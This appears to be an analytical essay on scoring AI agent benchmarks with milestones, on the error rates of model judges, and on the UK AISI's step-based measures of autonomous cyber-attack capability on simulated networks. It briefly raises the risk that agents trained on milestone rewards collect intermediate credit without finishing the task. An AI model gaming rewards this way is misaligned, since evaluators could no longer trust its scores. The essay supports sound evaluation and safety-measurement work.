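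The published DataClawBench tasks vary in the same way. In the pharmaceutical task, each of Shanghai's four indicators is a separate milestone. In the food and drink task, the reference solution calculates six measures for Beijing in a single step. If that task's milestones match the solution's steps, an agent that calculates three of the four indicators gets credit for three milestones, while one that calculates five of the six measures gets none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail depends on the annotators' judgement, and call their milestones "one plausible reference".

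Annotation cost also affects how many milestones each task has. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates phone apps, describes three to six subgoals per task as a balance between precision and this cost. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, averages about 27 checkpoints per task.

### Weights

Splitting a milestone into three that always occur together has the same effect as tripling its weight. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, gives the general formula:

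score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Kr_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here r is a subtask's score, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal can get more when needed. If the first milestone in the example has weight w and the others have weight 1, Elm scores w/(w + 3) and Fir scores (w + 2)/(2(w + 3)), so Elm leads when w is greater than 2.

If one agent reaches every milestone at least as often as another, no choice of weights can rank it lower. The order of Elm and Fir does depend on the weights, because Elm reaches the first milestone more often and Fir reaches the next two more often. Benchmarks could publish how often each agent reached each milestone so that readers can check whether a ranking depends on the weights.

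*MarrBench* (2026), which tests agents on classic computer-vision tasks, changed its scoring weights after the main runs, raising the average share for pixel-level accuracy from 49 to 70 per cent. All ten models' scores fell by between 1.8 and 6.0 points, but their order stayed the same.

The gap between two models could therefore have changed by as much as 4.2 points. On DataClawBench's hard tasks, adjacent models from second to eighth place on GPR are 1.2 to 3.8 points apart, so a 4.2-point change could reorder several of them. It would not close the 13.7-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.5.

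A milestone score also depends on the rule for combining milestones. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint editing, found that an earlier rule could give 0 to an attempt that had made meaningful progress. Its own formula gives important items more weight, and an error on a minor item lowers the score without reducing it to 0.

### Valid routes that skip milestones

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) takes the checkpoints for each computer-security challenge from one published solution. This is reasonable because each challenge has a single solution path, but data analysis tasks usually have several.

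In the pharmaceutical task, an agent can use each province's raw number of companies and policies without dividing by the national totals, because the rescaling cancels any constant factor. This shortcut would miss four of the eight milestones: the two national totals and Shanghai's two shares. If the agent then made a mistake in the last calculation, it would score 3/8, while an agent that followed the reference solution and made the same mistake would score 7/8. The judge's instructions allow any method, but only if it produces the listed values.

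Comparing several possible routes can reduce this problem. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draft about six plans for each task. Software then discards plans that use unavailable tools, contain circular dependencies or pass incompatible inputs, and keeps a milestone only if more than half of the remaining plans include it.

Suppose three of six plans look up a contact by name and three by date. Neither search becomes a milestone, so an agent can use either without losing credit. If four plans search by name, that search becomes a milestone, and an agent that searches by date loses credit. All the plans come from the same model, Qwen3-Max, so they may share its tendencies.

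Shi and colleagues compared their generated milestones with experts' milestones for ToolSandbox, a set of tool-use tasks. They found that 84.0 per cent of the generated tool operations matched the experts', and that the generated milestones included 81.9 per cent of the operations the experts had listed.

Their method also ranked four models in a different order than a single score for the whole run did. Five of the six pairs of models kept their order on ToolSandbox, and four of six did on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark with only 39 usable tasks. They emphasise that their scores separate the models more widely, but a wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate. In a smaller test, about four fifths of the extra spread disappeared when they turned off a rule that stops hopeless runs early.

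### DataClawBench's judge

On DataClawBench, GLM-5 decides which milestones a run reached. It sees the reference steps, the expected values and a reconstruction of the run. The scoring rules could bias progress in both directions:

| Rule | Could raise progress | Could lower progress |
|---|---|---|
| A value within 1 per cent counts as correct | A slightly wrong total, such as 445 companies instead of 449 | A rounded value, such as 0.16 instead of 0.162 |
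| A correct later milestone can imply the earlier ones it depends on | Results that the run never found | No obvious case |
| The judge sees tool output only where a number matches a milestone | Chance matches | Names and other results without numbers |
| The judge is also a contestant | GLM-5's own runs | Other agents' runs, if it is stricter with them |

Crediting earlier milestones because a later one was reached could change a single run's score a lot. The instructions describe the milestones as a logical chain but don't list which ones depend on which. In the pharmaceutical run, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the seventh milestone, Shanghai's share of research staff, without reaching the second, the national policy count. A judge that assumed each milestone required all the earlier ones would have given the run 7/8 instead of 5/8. The published score avoids this mistake, but the judge has to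 work out the dependencies for each run.

The number filter may favour agents that work longer and write more. Gemini made far more requests than Kimi on failed tasks, so its records probably contain more chance matches. It also wrote about four times as much per task. The filter doesn't remove the agent's own text, so Gemini had more opportunities to mention a province or industry where the judge could see it. Both effects would widen Gemini's lead on GPR.

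The judge's errors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If both agents really reached 15.0 per cent of the milestones on hard tasks, and the judge made no mistakes about Kimi, it would have to credit Gemini with about 16 per cent of the milestones that Gemini missed. If both really reached 28.7 per cent, the judge would have to overlook almost half of the milestones that Kimi reached. Errors at the same rate for both agents would shrink the gap, so they can't explain it.

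GLM-5 shows no obvious bias towards its own milestones, since it ranks lower on progress than on accuracy at every difficulty level. However, it also graded the final answers, and grading its own answers leniently could produce the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues report no comparison between GLM-5's milestone decisions and human labels. The size of the judge's errors is therefore unknown.

### How often model judges are wrong

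*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 model judges with human labels. Five models produced 1,000 runs on 200 tasks, including web research, tool use and customer service. Two trained annotators independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. After a mistake, every later step that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected the mistake.

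The two annotators agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.767. Both could consult labels from three language models, which may have made their own labels more alike. But the final human labels matched each model's only 66.9 to 72.1 per cent of the time, so the annotators didn't just copy them.

These are the results for some of the 20 judges. A judge also gets credit for locating the first error if it correctly finds no errors in a run.

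| Judge | Correct step labels (%) | First error located (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

Even the best judge mislabelled almost one step in five. Fan and colleagues examined two judges' errors in detail and found that both labelled too many steps as helpful and had the most trouble with neutral steps. If judges were similarly lenient about milestones, progress scores would rise most for agents that reach few of them, which would bring the agents' scores closer together.

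Milestone scoring today probably has lower error rates than these, because newer models are likely to be better judges and checking whether a certain value appears in a record is easier than deciding whether a search was useful. On BIABench, which also asks for broader judgements, a biologist and the judging model agreed only moderately.

Imperfect step labels can still help judges choose between attempts. Fan and colleagues had five judges choose the best of eight attempts at web research tasks. Combining each judge's prediction of success with its step labels improved every judge's choices, by 1.9 to 15.0 percentage points.

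They also found that Qwen3-4B, the smallest agent, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop before making more mistakes. Stopping early doesn't raise milestone progress, which is calculated by dividing by a fixed number of milestones.

A judge's verdict also depends on how much of the run it is given. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, studied agents that search for the files they need to change to fix a software bug. They asked the same judge which step was to blame, using the same instructions but either including or hiding the later steps. When they included the later steps, the judge blamed a later step in 59 of 70 runs and an earlier step in one. The average shift was 54 per cent of the run's length. Two other judge models showed the same tendency on a smaller set of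 runs.

The later choice isn't necessarily wrong, since the effects of a mistake may only become clear afterwards. He and colleagues tried to measure how much individual steps mattered by restarting runs eight times from each of 190 points. Only 5.3 per cent of the measured effects were statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers therefore had no reliable answer to check the judge's choices against. Individual steps may still matter, because eight restarts are too few to detect small effects.

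DataClawBench's judge is also given the whole run. Hindsight probably affects its milestone decisions less, because it has expected values to check for. The benchmark's breakpoints deserve more caution than GPR, because one wrong decision about an early milestone can move the breakpoint a long way but changes progress by only one milestone.

### Checks without a model judge

A program can check a milestone when reaching it changes something in the environment. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* runs a fixed grading program in the agent's workspace after each attempt. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the computer's final state and ignores the order of the agent's steps, so different routes can earn the same credit. Model judges contribute 11.53 per cent of its total score. Its designers test each judging prompt on labelled examples of correct results and similar-looking wrong ones before using it.

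Even good records may lack evidence for a milestone. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) credits a subgoal only when a recorded change supports it and treats missing evidence as failure. This prevents false credit but can lower the scores of agents with incomplete records. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) instead lets the judge abstain when evidence is missing. It also links each checklist item to a quotation from the task, which makes it harder for designers to invent requirements.

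These methods are harder to apply to DataClawBench because its intermediate results are mostly facts and calculations, and the agent can't change the database. Designers could ask agents to save each result in a file, but listing the required results would reveal much of the solution.

For research tasks, a program can check which documents the agent opened. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) did this with 96 questions about a simulated company. It scored the answer and the search separately. The search scores include whether the agent looked in the required places and used only documents it was allowed to see.

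One question was whether a page about an employee's work existed. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, said it didn't, but had never opened the page. The program scored the answer 0 and the search 0.273, while Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

The two judges saw only the question and the response, while the program had the correct answer and the record of the search. A judge with that record might have noticed the missing page. Flynt reports the judges' scores for this one case, so the experiment doesn't give an error rate for model judges.

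The program gives the same score every time, but its rules can be questionable. Another question asked whether a human-resources employee could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The official answer is no, because the employee's role has no access to meeting transcripts. The agent answered yes, partly because the employee had attended another meeting with both colleagues. The shared meeting doesn't prove the employee knew, but people learn things in conversation, and the access rules don't account for that.

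Software drafts the rules from an observed run, and a person then reviews them. If that run never needed a particular check, the reviewer has to notice that it is missing. The program also can't detect evidence that the agent used without a recorded tool call.

### Repeating the judging and the attempts

Asking a model judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer can remove some random errors. Chong and colleagues do this for each subgoal. It doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. If the judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three votes is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 6 per cent.

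Chong and colleagues report high agreement between their judge and a human rater. But the judge uses only the record of the run, so it can't verify whether a database changed if the record doesn't show it.

MaxProgressRate@k scores an agent by the best of its k attempts, which reduces the effect of one unlucky run but can hide how unreliable the agent is. On easy airline tasks with an expert simulated user, five of the six models, all now outdated, had a best progress of 1.00 over 20 attempts, while their average progress ranged from 0.65 to 0.95.

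Taking the best attempt also makes false credit from the judge more likely to count. Suppose an agent always misses one milestone, and the judge wrongly credits it in 5 per cent of attempts. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts appears complete is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simulated user can also affect the ranking. With an expert user on the easy airline tasks, Mistral Nemo averaged 0.87 progress and GPT-4o mini 0.70. With a non-expert who gave vague instructions, GPT-4o mini scored higher, averaging 0.61 to Mistral Nemo's 0.49.

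### Credit for unfinished work

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a progress score can reward useless work. A client who wants to know where to build a factory gains nothing from seven correct intermediate results if the final answer names the wrong province. An agent can also do damage while making progress. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* therefore includes a veto for errors that can't be undone. In a task that involves giving coins to a video, the agent loses all credit if it spends them without permission or acts on the wrong video. Runs that do no harm but produce a useless result still earn partial credit.

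People usually defend milestones as a diagnostic tool. A developer needs to know whether an agent failed to find the right company or dropped a minus sign at the end, because the two errors need different fixes. This is a good reason to record milestones, but not to assume that the agent with more progress is better.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest using milestones as training rewards, where the objection is more serious. An agent could learn to collect rewards for intermediate results without finishing the task, unless the reward for the final answer is large enough.

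Unfinished work can be valuable if someone else can complete it. An analyst could take the two correct medians from Claude's property run and subtract one from the other in seconds. But the analyst would first have to check the medians, because in real work there is no list of correct milestones.

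## Capability tests in which almost no run succeeds

Progress scores are also useful in tests of dangerous capabilities. Governments test whether AI agents could carry out a cyber-attack, and on the hardest tests every agent may fail. Final accuracy then doesn't show whether agents are improving or which one is closest to succeeding. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore counts the steps each run completes as well as the runs that finish.

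### Scoring "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known test of this kind is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company network. The attack is a chain of 32 steps with nine named milestones. A run's score is the number of steps it completes within its token budget, and only a run that reaches step 32 is complete. The agent starts with access to the network, which has deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders. A complete run therefore doesn't show that the agent could attack a well-defended company.

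If an agent finishes none of its ten attempts, its true completion rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval). The step average can narrow this range. Every complete run contributes 32 steps, so

completion rate ≤ average steps / 32

An agent whose true average is 1.7 steps can't finish more than about 5 per cent of its runs.

The later steps take longer on average, so a step count makes an agent look closer to finishing than it is. In AISI's paper on the test, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run by any of seven models released up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. The paper equates those 22 steps with about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole test, or 43 per cent. An expert would therefore average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps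 and 48 minutes on each of the last ten.

### Average steps and complete runs

None of those seven models finished. At a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 with the same budget as Mythos Preview.

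| Model | Date | Token budget (millions) | Average steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100 | chart only | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 100 | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none reported |
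| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 100 | chart only | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 100 | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | none reported |

The results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports three completions for GPT-5.5. AISI had first reported two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's own post calls the model GPT-5.5, but The Decoder labels the OpenAI model in the later chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so AISI may have tested a different version. AISI also raised its estimate of the time a human expert would need, from 14 hours in the paper to about 20 in later posts.

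GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. On short tasks that test a single security skill, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on The Last Ones, a multi-step test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that the step curve can't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or was unable to keep a long plan going.

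### Whether any models change places

No two models in the table clearly change order between steps and completions. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 on both. The later version of Mythos must also lead Opus 4.6 on steps, since its six complete runs alone add 19.2 steps to its average. GPT-5.5 could lead Opus 4.6 on completions but trail it on steps only if its seven unfinished runs averaged about nine steps or fewer, which is unlikely because its curve climbs steeply alongside that of Mythos in AISI's chart. Most of the other models have no complete runs, so only steps can rank them against each other.

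Ten attempts per model are too few to establish most of these differences. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally likely to finish, and three of their 20 runs did, all three would come from the same model 21 per cent of the time. A model needs at least five completions in ten to be significantly ahead of one with none. The later version of Mythos, with six, is significantly ahead of Opus 4.6, but its lead over the earlier version, which had three, could easily be due to chance. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between completion rates of 30 and 60 per cent.

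Steps are only slightly more informative. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 steps, so the other seven averaged 17.7. Even if those seven all stopped at the same point, the standard deviation over the ten runs would still be 6.9 steps. If Opus 4.6 varied by the same amount, its six-step deficit would be about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

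By the same calculation, the two models got about equally far in their failed runs. Mythos Preview averaged 17.7 steps when it failed, and Opus 4.6, which always failed, averaged 16. The runs that Mythos finished account for more than four of the six steps between the models' overall averages. A score like GPR, which leaves out successful runs, would have rated the two models almost equally, even though Mythos had begun to succeed.

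The order could also differ on another network. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of individual tasks, depending on the task set.

### Whether step averages gave warning

The average number of steps completed rose as models got closer to finishing, but simple extrapolation from it would have put the first completion later than April 2026, when Mythos Preview finished. At 10 million tokens, the average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months, a pace at which it would reach 32 in early 2030. If it instead kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 32 around February 2027.

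Part of the error comes from extrapolating the average number of steps completed, which reaches 32 only when every run finishes, to predict when the first run will finish. The chain model with the same chance of success, p, at every step gives a better forecast. Each average in the table below corresponds to one value of p, and the expected completion rate is p³².

| Model and token budget | Average steps | Implied p | Implied completion rate | Complete runs |
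|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million | 1.7 | 0.63 | less than 1 in a million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million | 9.8 | 0.91 | 5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | 0.95 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100 million | 22 | 0.98 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

By this calculation, a completed run by Opus 4.6 would not have been surprising. An agent with a 22 per cent completion rate fails ten times in a row about 9 per cent of the time. The implied rates are probably too high, because the last steps take human experts longer and are likely to be harder for agents too. Still, an analyst who had Opus 4.6's results at 100 million tokens could reasonably have warned that the next model might finish.

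AISI's other early test, "Cooling Tower", gave much less warning. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In the paper, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish the test in April, but the later version finished it in three of ten attempts in May. Because the test has so few steps and the paper's runs stalled early, the averages contained almost no information about the rest of the task.

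AISI also expected its newer test, "Zero Energy", to stay unsolved for longer than it did. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberate route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than intended. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the run counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

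When two models always finish, neither completions nor steps can separate them, but time and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero completions are harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI acknowledges the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

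When tests get harder, final accuracy can again fail to separate agents. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model with a closed one on three new networks. Neither model finished the hardest network, so only a measure of progress could rank them there.

### How the token budget affects both measures

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. AISI's paper found that steps rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, which for Opus 4.6 gives

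average steps ≈ 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(tokens / 10 million)

If this trend continued to a billion tokens, Opus 4.6 would average about 22 steps, the same as Mythos Preview with 100 million. AISI hasn't tested a budget that large on The Last Ones, but it found no plateau up to 100 million.

A small token budget reduces completions more than it reduces the step average. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. At a limit of 10 million, Mythos Preview would have had zero completions, like every other model, and only its step average would have shown its lead. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out.

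The token budget can also change how models rank by steps completed. In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, so a test that stopped there would have ranked it narrowly first. With 100 million tokens, it finished behind Opus 4.6. AISI finds that newer models generally gain more from additional tokens, so a low limit tends to hide their advantage.

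Runs with larger token budgets cost more, which limits the number of attempts. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It ran some older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a completion rate as high as 45 per cent.

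### Estimating a rare success from its milestones

A step average contains no information about steps that no run has reached. As of February 2026, no run on The Last Ones had got past step 22, so nobody had seen an agent attempt the last ten steps. The milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, avoids this by starting some runs partway through a task. The evaluators prepare the state an agent would be in after each milestone, run the agent several times from there, and record how often it reaches the next one. They then multiply the pass rates, as in the chain model.

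Suppose a task has four milestones, and in 100 runs at each the agent passes 50, 40, 30 and 20 times. The estimated success rate is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012

or 1.2 per cent. If that is the true rate, 100 runs of the whole task would produce no success at all about 30 per cent of the time. The standard error would be 1.1 percentage points for the whole-task runs and 0.36 for the milestone estimate. The estimate is more precise because every milestone gets 100 runs. In runs of the whole task, only about six in 100 would reach the last milestone.

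Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, proved that the milestone estimate never varies more than the whole-task estimate with the same number of runs per milestone, provided the milestones really are necessary. They then tested its accuracy on ten tasks with two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, starting later milestones from runs that had passed the earlier ones. These are five of the ten results, as percentages:

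| Task | Milestone estimate | Success, every milestone correct and in order | Success, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a program | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Solve a chain of puzzles in folders | 39.2 | 46 | 79 |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 55.6 | 58 | 91 |
| Write and use a number-sequence program | 66.6 | 72 | 76 |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95.2 | 96 | 96 |

When a run had to submit every milestone correctly and in order to count as a success, the success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent interval on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimate was too low on all ten. Agents often reached the right answer without submitting every intermediate result correctly, which the method treats as impossible.

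On two of the seven tasks, the success rate was less than two percentage points above the interval, which is within the error of 100 runs. The program-modification task is more worrying, although it had only three successes. It is the only task where success was rare, which is the case the method is meant for, and the estimate was 30 times too low. With an error like this, someone deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous model would underestimate its risk, which is more harmful than overestimating it.

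If an agent never passes one of the milestones, multiplying the milestone pass rates gives an estimate of zero. In that case, Phuong and colleagues have a human expert choose among the model's suggested next actions. The model ranks its suggestions by probability, and choosing the i-th suggestion multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even when the expert always takes the first suggestion, each step halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps reduce it to 0.1 per cent. On the doubling task, this method gave an estimate of 0.4 per cent for an agent that succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

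### One attempt or many

A low success rate for one attempt may not be reassuring if an attacker can try again. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the risk then depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has k milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability p, and it can make B attempts at single milestones. The chance of finishing is approximately

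B × pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start

(B × p)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed

With four milestones, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the probability is one in ten billion in the first case and about four in a million in the second.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which has four milestones. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each milestone, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for a single attempt at the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used those 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make with its chance of finishing still below 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

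Both figures assume that, whatever has happened earlier in the task, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the prepared runs. This assumption fails if a hidden factor affects every milestone. The product of stage pass rates is too low for the same reason when the same tasks are hard at every stage. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of being able to use a piece of software, and that alone decides whether it passes both milestones of a task, multiplying the pass rates from separate tests gives 1 per cent for the whole task, but the true rate is 10 per cent.

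An agent that fails at a step during a long run on The Last Ones can try again without starting over, so the case in which it keeps its progress is the closer match. A larger token budget allows more retries, so milestone pass rates from short runs could badly underestimate what the same agent would do with 100 million tokens.
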